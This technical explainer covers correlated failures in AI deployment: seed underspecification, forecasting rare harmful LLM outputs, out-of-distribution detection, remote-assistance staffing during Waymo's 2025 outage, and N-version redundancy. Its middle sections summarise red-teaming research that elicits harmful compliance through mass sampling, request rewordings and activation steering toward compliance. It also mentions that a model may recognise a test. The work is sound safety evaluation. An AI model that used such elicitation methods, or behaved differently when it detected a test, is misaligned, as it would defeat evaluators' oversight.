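A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with epidemic forecasts. Early case counts show only how fast infections grow, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A disease that lasts ten days with a transmission rate of 0.3 a day grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one that lasts two days with a transmission rate of 0.7. Both fit the early data equally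 well, but in the standard epidemic model, the ten-day disease has 30% of the population ill at its peak, and the two-day disease has less than 5%.

The team then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that controls the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary held-out photographs and on distorted copies.

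| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Models two standard deviations below and above the average would classify about 15% and 24% of the pixelated images correctly. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would not have helped, because the researchers found no clear correlation between that score and accuracy on the distorted images.

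The pattern also appeared in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten versions, again different only in their random starting values, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

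If the weakness had come only from a misleading pattern in the training data, every model trained on them should have had it. Here it depended on the random seed, and the held-out score did not show whether the developer had shipped a model with the weakness. If a hundred clinics buy the new camera, they all get the same model, trained from one seed, so they learn little from the average over many seeds. The developer has to stress-test the exact model it intends to release, and repeat the tests each time it retrains.

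The largest language model in that study had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. More recent evidence shows that tied scores can hide differences between larger models too, though these models had different designs and training data. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

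### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a query that has drawn a safe answer may still draw a harmful one next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Even a test with no failures can contain some queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and others of one in a thousand, and this difference makes a forecast possible.

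Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It is roughly the value to expect for the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it often follows

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b ln n,

where a and b are constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel. They estimate a and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

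Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the exponent of Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Basis |
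|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all combinations of sizes.

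The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. The absolute error averaged less than two percentage points, so the largest relative errors were mostly in forecasts of tiny probabilities. In a safety test, it is more dangerous for a forecast to be too low than too high. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

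The main experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer for each subject, which takes a single calculation, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers instead counted harmful answers in repeated samples. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries draws a harmful answer, if each gets one reply:

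1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This can be high even when no single query is dangerous. A million queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

### Estimating rare answers to one query

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They use the estimator from the taxi example, but x is now the model's answer, p(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and q(x) is the probability that a less safe copy of the model gives it.

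The researchers make the copy by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Harmful answers remain rare if the shift is too weak, but if it is too strong, the copy gives answers that the original almost never would, and the importance weights become erratic. The researchers therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the opening of each answer, and choose the settings by the cross-entropy method. Corso and colleagues describe a similar approach for other learned systems, using earlier, less safe versions of a system to learn where the current one might fail.

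The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But the brute-force figures came from 10,000 answers per query, and the comparison left out queries for which none of those answers was harmful, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have, and it needs another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

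Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. A test that includes only one wording of each request could miss such failures.

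The 7,725 reworded queries then served as a test of forecasting. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of them to an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as queries that users would send later. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the forecast probability that at least one of n later queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were close to what happened in the larger deployment set. But the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both the evaluation and deployment sets. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request fell into the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of every request. The forecasts' accuracy is therefore good evidence that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings of known requests, but weak evidence about new requests. To test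 forecasts for new requests, the researchers could have kept all 25 versions of each request in the same set.

The sample of 7,725 also provides less evidence than 7,725 independent observations would. If the correlation between rewordings of the same request were 0.5, the effective sample size for estimating an average would be about 590.

### When later queries are not independent draws

Both forecasting methods assume that later queries are independent draws from the distribution that supplied the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by generating all the queries on a subject with the same prompt and splitting them at random. They did not study later queries drawn from a different distribution, though they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it.

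If failures are correlated but the distribution stays the same, the forecast can overestimate the chance of any failure on a given day and greatly underestimate how many occur together. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and its average failure rate is one in ten million. With independent failures, about 10% of days have at least one. If all the failures instead came from a shared condition present on one day in 1,000, that day would have about 100 failures and the other 999 days would have none.

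A more serious problem arises if the common cause never occurred during the test. In the table of forecasts above, the worst query's elicitation probability reaches 1% at about 50,000 queries. If an update made every query a hundred times as likely to draw a harmful answer, that probability would reach 1% at about 1,000 queries. The original test could not have predicted this, because the line describes how risk grows with the number of queries while the model and the conditions stay the same. Testing more queries under those conditions would estimate the line more accurately but would not show how far an update might move it.

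Testers can make a separate forecast for each condition they can simulate, such as a new system prompt or a failed search tool. Jones and colleagues also suggest recalculating the forecast from live traffic. A developer could then notice the highest elicitation probabilities rising before a harmful answer appeared, if the change was gradual. If a bad update reached everyone in an hour, the developer might have little time to act on the warning.

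### Testing all users together

To find out what a shared condition does, testers can apply it to many simulated users in the same run. Suppose 1,000 clinics use a model that reads blood test results from one laboratory company, and the company changes its units for glucose from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. Every glucose figure becomes about 18 times smaller. A joint stress test of this change could work as follows:

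1. Choose the shared condition once for the whole run, including details such as when the change takes effect and whether the feed labels the new units.
2. Give each simulated clinic its own patients and questions, and send all of them through the changed feed.
3. Count how many clinics receive a wrong answer.
4. Repeat the run with the old units and the same patients, to see which failures the change caused.
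5. Do all of this again with other details and other patients.

Testing one clinic per run would give the same average failure rate as testing all 1,000. But a rate of 40% could mean that about 400 clinics fail in every run, perhaps because the model misreads certain kinds of patient record. It could also mean that all 1,000 fail in 40% of the runs, perhaps because every clinic's result depends on whether the feed labels its units. Only a count of failures within each run can distinguish these cases.

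A joint run also strains any resources the users share. If the laboratory's support desk can help 50 clinics an hour, it will cope when one clinic has a failure but not when 400 do at once.

Testers should also stage outages, for example by making a payment service unavailable to every simulated agent for ten minutes and then restoring it. Agents that each behave sensibly when tested alone might all retry in the same second and bring the service down again.

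To test how a model handles breaking news, testers could invent an event and insert reports of it into the pages that the model's search tool returns. They would then have thousands of simulated users ask about it in their own words. Because the answer isn't in the model's training data, the test measures whether the model searches and whether it accepts what it finds. The story has to be plausible, or the model may recognise the test.

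Lee and colleagues ran something close to a joint test by simulating encounters between three aircraft that all carried the same version of ACAS X. The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the system instructed all three pilots to climb or descend at the same rate, so they approached one another without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X assigns climbs and descents through messages between pairs of aircraft, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. A test with two aircraft could not have produced this failure. However, it arose from communication between the aircraft, and the clinics have no such communication.

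Ordinary adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues formulate it, can overlook shared conditions because it assumes that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next. Suppose a sensor is out of action 1% of the time, always for ten seconds at a stretch. An outage then begins about once every 1,000 seconds. But a model that treats each second as independent gives ten bad seconds in a row a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, so the search will rank almost any other route to failure as more likely. Testers can fix this by making "outage in progress" part of the simulator's state. Similarly, they should count the probability of a condition that affects many users once, not separately for each user.

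Once the condition is a single event, importance sampling can estimate how often many users will fail together. Suppose the testers expect a change of units on one day in 1,000 and include it in half of their 200 runs. Each run with the change has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If more than 300 clinics fail in 80 of those 100 runs, and in none of the others, the estimated probability of such a day is 80 × 0.002 / 200, or 0.08%. The sample size for this estimate is 200, although the runs contain 200,000 simulated clinic-days.

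The figure of one day in 1,000 has to come from outside the simulator, and any error in it carries through to the result. Past records can supply the figure for power cuts. For a change that the laboratory has never made, the testers may have no defensible figure and can then report only how many clinics would fail if the change happened.

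## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a fallback

Testers can't simulate every condition that users will meet, so many systems also check during use whether each input looks unlike the training data. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. If it does, the system uses a fallback, such as asking a person, refusing to answer or stopping. When many users share a model, one event can send all of their inputs to the same few people, and if the detector misses a condition for one user, it may miss it for everyone.

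### A score and a threshold

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones.

Most scores reuse a classifier's own calculations. A neural network that sorts images into classes first converts an image x into a list of numbers called features, h(x). It then combines the features into one number for each class k, called a logit, zₖ. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

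pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Each formula below gives a higher value to a less familiar input:

| Score | Formula | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ | No class has a high probability |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zₖ) | All the logits are low |
| Distance in feature space | minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) | The features are far from the average of every class |
| Estimated density | −ln p̂(x) | A model of the training inputs gives this one a low probability density |

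The softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy also depends on their size. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat the logits 10 and 7, and a photograph of an airplane the logits 3 and 0. The softmax probability of "cat" is 95% for both. But the energy is about −10 for the cat and −3 for the airplane, so flagging inputs with energy above −5 would flag only the airplane.

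In the distance score, known as the Mahalanobis distance, μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and the matrix C describes how features vary around those averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction where training examples vary little. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first direction and 0.25 in the second.

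Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the percentage of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar test inputs.

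A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose they make up 0.1% of a service's traffic:

| Input | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 1.9% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

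A common cause changes these proportions. If a storm makes half of all inputs unfamiliar, the same detector flags half of the traffic, and 95% of its alarms are true. The total number of alarms can therefore be informative even when a single alarm means little. If the unfamiliar share rose from 0.1% to 1%, the count would rise from 50,900 to 59,000 per million inputs. If alarms were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be only about 220. But in practice false alarms also cluster, so an operator would need to know how much the count varies on ordinary days.

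### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input can differ from the training data without being likely to cause an error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a robot trained on camera data from buildings with white ceilings. Its neural network may become highly uncertain in a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

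Models can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues point out that a traffic-sign detector may have seen a particular sign in training and still have failed to learn it. A score that measures only distance from the training data would not flag that sign. The taxpayers who all received the same wrong answer about a deduction had also asked an ordinary question. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and in that case no check of the inputs alone can detect it.

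An operator who uses a detector of unfamiliar inputs to prevent wrong answers is using unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. How well this works depends on the task, and a good AUROC for separating two sets of images is not enough to show that it works. The operator also needs to know how often the model is wrong on the inputs the detector flags and on those it passes.

### The argument that the usual scores cannot work

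Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate the familiar classes from one another. An unfamiliar object may differ from all of them in ways the model never learned to represent, so the features the model computes for it may look like those of a familiar class. The logits, which are computed from those features, will then look normal too.

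A small network trained to sort images of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was given images of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not needed any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

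To find out how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features that larger image models produced for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle was also given the correct labels, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on a difficult set of new objects was over 5%. They call this error irreducible, but strictly it is the limit for linear classifiers, and a more complicated classifier might separate the same features better.

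The distance score also did worse than the oracle because most features were irrelevant to the comparison. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, chosen with knowledge of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one model, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which images will turn up can't choose the best directions in advance.

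Scores based on logits have a further problem, because they measure uncertainty about which familiar label to assign. A photograph of a desk may be hard to label because it shows both a keyboard and a mouse, yet be entirely typical of the training data. With such multi-label images as the familiar set, the AUROC for recognising new objects was only about 0.6. Conversely, the models were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about familiar images. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues set thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed as well. (They call this figure FPR@95, but it is a rate of missed detections, not the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.)

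A test with text gave even higher figures. It used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96% accurate on familiar data. At the same setting, the uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of the items in one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and 92% in another. However, SNLI poses the same task with sentences from a different source, so the model may have answered many of its items correctly. In that case, failing to detect the shift would not necessarily hurt users.

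Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine feature and logit scores | No consistent improvement over either alone |
| Train the model to be uncertain about a set of outliers | Better detection on most sets of new objects, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10% |
| Add an "anything else" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples | Worked for bottles and cans, but not for hamsters and mice |
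| Measure uncertainty about the model's own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew |
| Use larger models and more varied data | Better detection, but slow progress on the hardest comparisons |

The fall in accuracy after outlier training matters to users who need the model to stay accurate under mild shifts. A hospital may prefer a model that reads slightly blurred scans correctly to one that flags them all.

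Estimating the density of inputs directly seems to avoid the classifier's limitations. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar inputs that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the centre far to the left ranks larger numbers as less familiar and gets 0.92. A better description of the training data can thus make a worse detector, and the developer would have to know where the unfamiliar inputs lie to see why.

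This is a strong argument against relying on a general-purpose detector to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. Detectors may still be useful, since in the same experiments they caught a substantial minority of unfamiliar images, and many more in some sets than in others.

### Detection as part of a safety argument

Safety engineers can use a detector that catches only some unfamiliar inputs, provided they know which ones. Hodge and colleagues' review makes the case for this. Engineers specify the conditions a system is designed for, such as European roads with rain up to a certain intensity, and call them its operational design domain. The argument that the system is safe applies only within that domain. If the system can leave the domain undetected, the argument may stop applying without anyone knowing.

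The review recommends setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". It also warns against treating those figures as measures of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still be dangerous if the remaining 1% leads to serious accidents. Most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the model, not how the resulting errors affect the rest of the system. Missed detections may matter more than the AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it.

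Whether an engineer can meet such a requirement depends on which unfamiliar inputs the test includes. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that measured performance depends heavily on this choice, and Li and colleagues' experiments show how large the effect is. An engineer can demonstrate that a detector flags 95% of images taken in fog, but not that it will flag 95% of everything the training data left out. The two papers are compatible if developers rely on detectors only for conditions they can name.

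For named conditions, the detector can be simple. In the example of the 1,000 clinics whose laboratory changes its units for glucose, a rule that flags readings outside the normal range for patients would catch the change immediately, without using a neural network's features. The rule would also flag nearly every glucose result at all 1,000 clinics on the same morning, and someone would have to deal with them.

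### How many people the fallback needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars. Each car sends a request for help once every ten hours, and a staff member takes two minutes to answer it. The company receives 100 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, so between three and four people are busy on average.

Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs some spare staff. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many. If A is the average number of busy staff and N is the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

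B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + B), where B = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A).

With A = 3.33 and N = 10, about one request in 400 has to wait. Ten people can therefore support 1,000 cars comfortably if the requests are independent.

Estimates for real traffic show similar savings in staff. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, simulated an ordinary weekday at 1,097 freeway merge points in southern California. They assumed a remote operator would watch each automated car whose merge could lead to a collision. This took over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car, and pooling staff across counties reduced the number further. Their formula for long-term staffing also assumes independent arrivals, and they suggest future work on days with unusual traffic.

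Now suppose a storm makes each of the 1,000 cars need help after every eight minutes of driving. With two minutes for the answer, each car sends a request every ten minutes, and 200 people are needed to handle them. The Erlang formula no longer applies to a team of ten, because work arrives faster than they can do it. Every car would send a request within eight minutes, and in that time the team could answer 40. The queue would stop growing only when so many cars were standing still that few were left to send new requests:

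| Staff on duty | Cars driving at any moment | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 190 minutes |
| 50 | 200 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 800 | none |

These figures assume evenly spaced requests, so even 200 people would leave some cars waiting in practice.

The average workload barely reflects this. If such a storm lasts one day a year, the annual average number of busy staff rises only from 3.3 to 3.9. A company that planned from that average would still hire about ten people.

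The shortage of remote operators grows if an event affects a whole city. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, only about one in eight could get one, even if all 19,072 operators worked at the same time.

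### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The cars could recognise a dark traffic light and followed the usual rule of treating the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

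Sometimes, however, a car sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together, and a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

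Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. A summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and some cars stopped more than once. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

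At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. The power cut had therefore overloaded the hotline as well as the remote assistance, when the city needed the hotline to report stranded cars.

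At the hearing, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. In December, its fleet had more than 2,500 cars across several cities. The company would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without the number of requests and the time each one took, outsiders can't calculate how many people would have been enough.

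Staff numbers may not have been the only problem. In the first days, some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, though Waymo later attributed the delays to the surge in requests. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays spiral. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering requests in order of arrival does little good if the first car in the queue can't move until another one does.

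Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo's account largely supports him. The cars recognised the dark traffic lights and usually crossed the intersections safely. But the company had kept a rule that worked for a small fleet in a small outage, and it didn't have enough people to apply that rule to hundreds of cars in a large one. A road test with one car would not have revealed the problem, because a single car would have received its answer promptly.

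Koopman was more worried about an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes him as saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that companies could handle one. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings, who told Axios that a power cut in California was "not an edge case", also wants backup staff for remote operations.

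Waymo changed both the detection and the fallback. An internal alert now uses the total number of alarms as a signal, warning staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company director told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights.

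The second change removes most of the requests instead of adding people to answer them. This seems reasonable if the checks were mostly unnecessary. The high share of stops that ended with the car driving on does not prove that they were, since some of those cars may have needed the advice they received. The change also makes a remote worker less likely to catch the mistake if the cars misclassify some kind of dark junction, and every car in the region will be following the same instruction.

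California's two regulators of driverless taxis, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said after the power cut that they were looking into it. In January the commission asked Waymo about the number, causes and effects of the stops. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand its service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

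### When the shared detector stays silent

Waymo's remote workers were overloaded because the cars detected an unusual condition. A detector that misses such a condition sends no cases to the fallback, so the model's wrong answers go straight to the users.

A detector normally gives identical inputs identical scores, so if it passes an unfamiliar input for one user, it will pass the same input for every other user with the same version and threshold. The detection rate alone does not show whether users share the same misses. Suppose that 1,000 clinics use the same model for reading scans, that they all buy the same new scanner, and that the detector has a 95% detection rate. If misses were independent, about 950 clinics would receive a warning with their first scan and most of the others with their second. But the detector might flag every scan from 19 out of 20 new types of scanner and none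 from the twentieth. In both cases, an average of 50 clinics would get no warning from their first scan, but in the second case, if the new scanner were of the missed type, none of the 1,000 clinics would get a warning, however many scans they ran.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that real detectors are often closer to the second case. The detectors' scores were nearly useless for some kinds of image, such as striped textures, but worked much better for others. An average over many kinds of unfamiliar input hides these differences, so a developer should report the detection rate for each kind separately.

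The problem is worse when the detector uses the model's own features. If those features don't distinguish a new condition from a familiar one, the model may give the wrong answer and the detector won't flag the input. The affected users then get wrong answers with no fallback, and an operator who watches the total number of alarms would see nothing unusual.

In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after incidents in which they drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). These repeated incidents could come from a shared blind spot, but the cars may instead have recognised the construction zones and chosen the wrong path through them. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so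 customers in other states lost the service too.

A developer can add a second detector that does not use the model's features. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model from "wrappers", which run a separate algorithm around it and can give an independent prediction. A wrapper can still miss the same inputs as the built-in detector if its training data have the same gaps. Its value depends on how often it catches inputs that the built-in detector misses, which the developer has to measure by testing the two together.

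## Whether different models fail independently

A second model helps only if it catches errors the first one makes. A user who doubts one model's answers could also ask another company's model every question, and act only when the two agree. With three or more models, the user could take the majority answer. If each model is wrong 1% of the time and their failures are independent, two models will both be wrong on one question in 10,000. In nearly every experiment so far, models have failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers disagree about how to measure and explain the excess.

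Engineers tried the idea on conventional software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on the output. With only two versions, the system can stop when they disagree. In the 1980s, the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Some advocates also wanted to test software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that any output they agreed on was correct. All these uses require that the versions seldom fail on the same input.

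### Why programs written separately fail together

Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and programmers tend to go wrong on the same ones. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this matters. Imagine all the programmers who could have been given the job, each with their own version of the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those versions that fail on it. If a developer picks two versions at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives

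P(one version fails) = E[θ] = p

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

because a variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average.

Let θ be the probability that a given input makes a version fail, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two separately written versions both fail is then p² + Var(θ). They fail independently only if Var(θ) is zero, which means that every input is equally likely to make a version fail. Keeping the programmers apart does not make Var(θ) zero, because their programs still have to handle the same hard inputs.

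Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. One version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual rate is 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 100 times higher. Comparing two versions would catch half of the first version's failures, rather than the 99.5% expected if failures were independent.

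With three versions, the majority fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is less than θ if θ is below one half and more than θ if it is above, so voting makes things worse on inputs that most versions get wrong. A single version has the same failure rate of 0.5% in every row of this table:

| Share of inputs that can cause failure | θ on those inputs | Two versions fail together | Majority of three fails |
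|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.56% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Extra versions help only in the first two rows. In the fourth row, adding versions to the vote would bring the failure rate closer to 0.625%, because the majority would be wrong on nearly every hard input.

The mixture model for users' failures also applies here, with θ in place of Q, except that the shared risk varies from input to input instead of from day to day. The correlation between two versions is again the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.5 in the example. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, because the chance of a joint failure depends on the input.

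### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in 1989 to versions that come from two different development methods, A and B, such as different algorithms or programming languages. Each method has its own θ, and the same steps give

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If method A tends to fail on inputs that method B handles well, a version built with A and a version built with B fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose each method's versions fail only on the 1% of inputs that are hard for that method, and each hard input defeats half of them. If no input is hard for both methods, the two versions never fail together. But if more than 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together more often than independence predicts.

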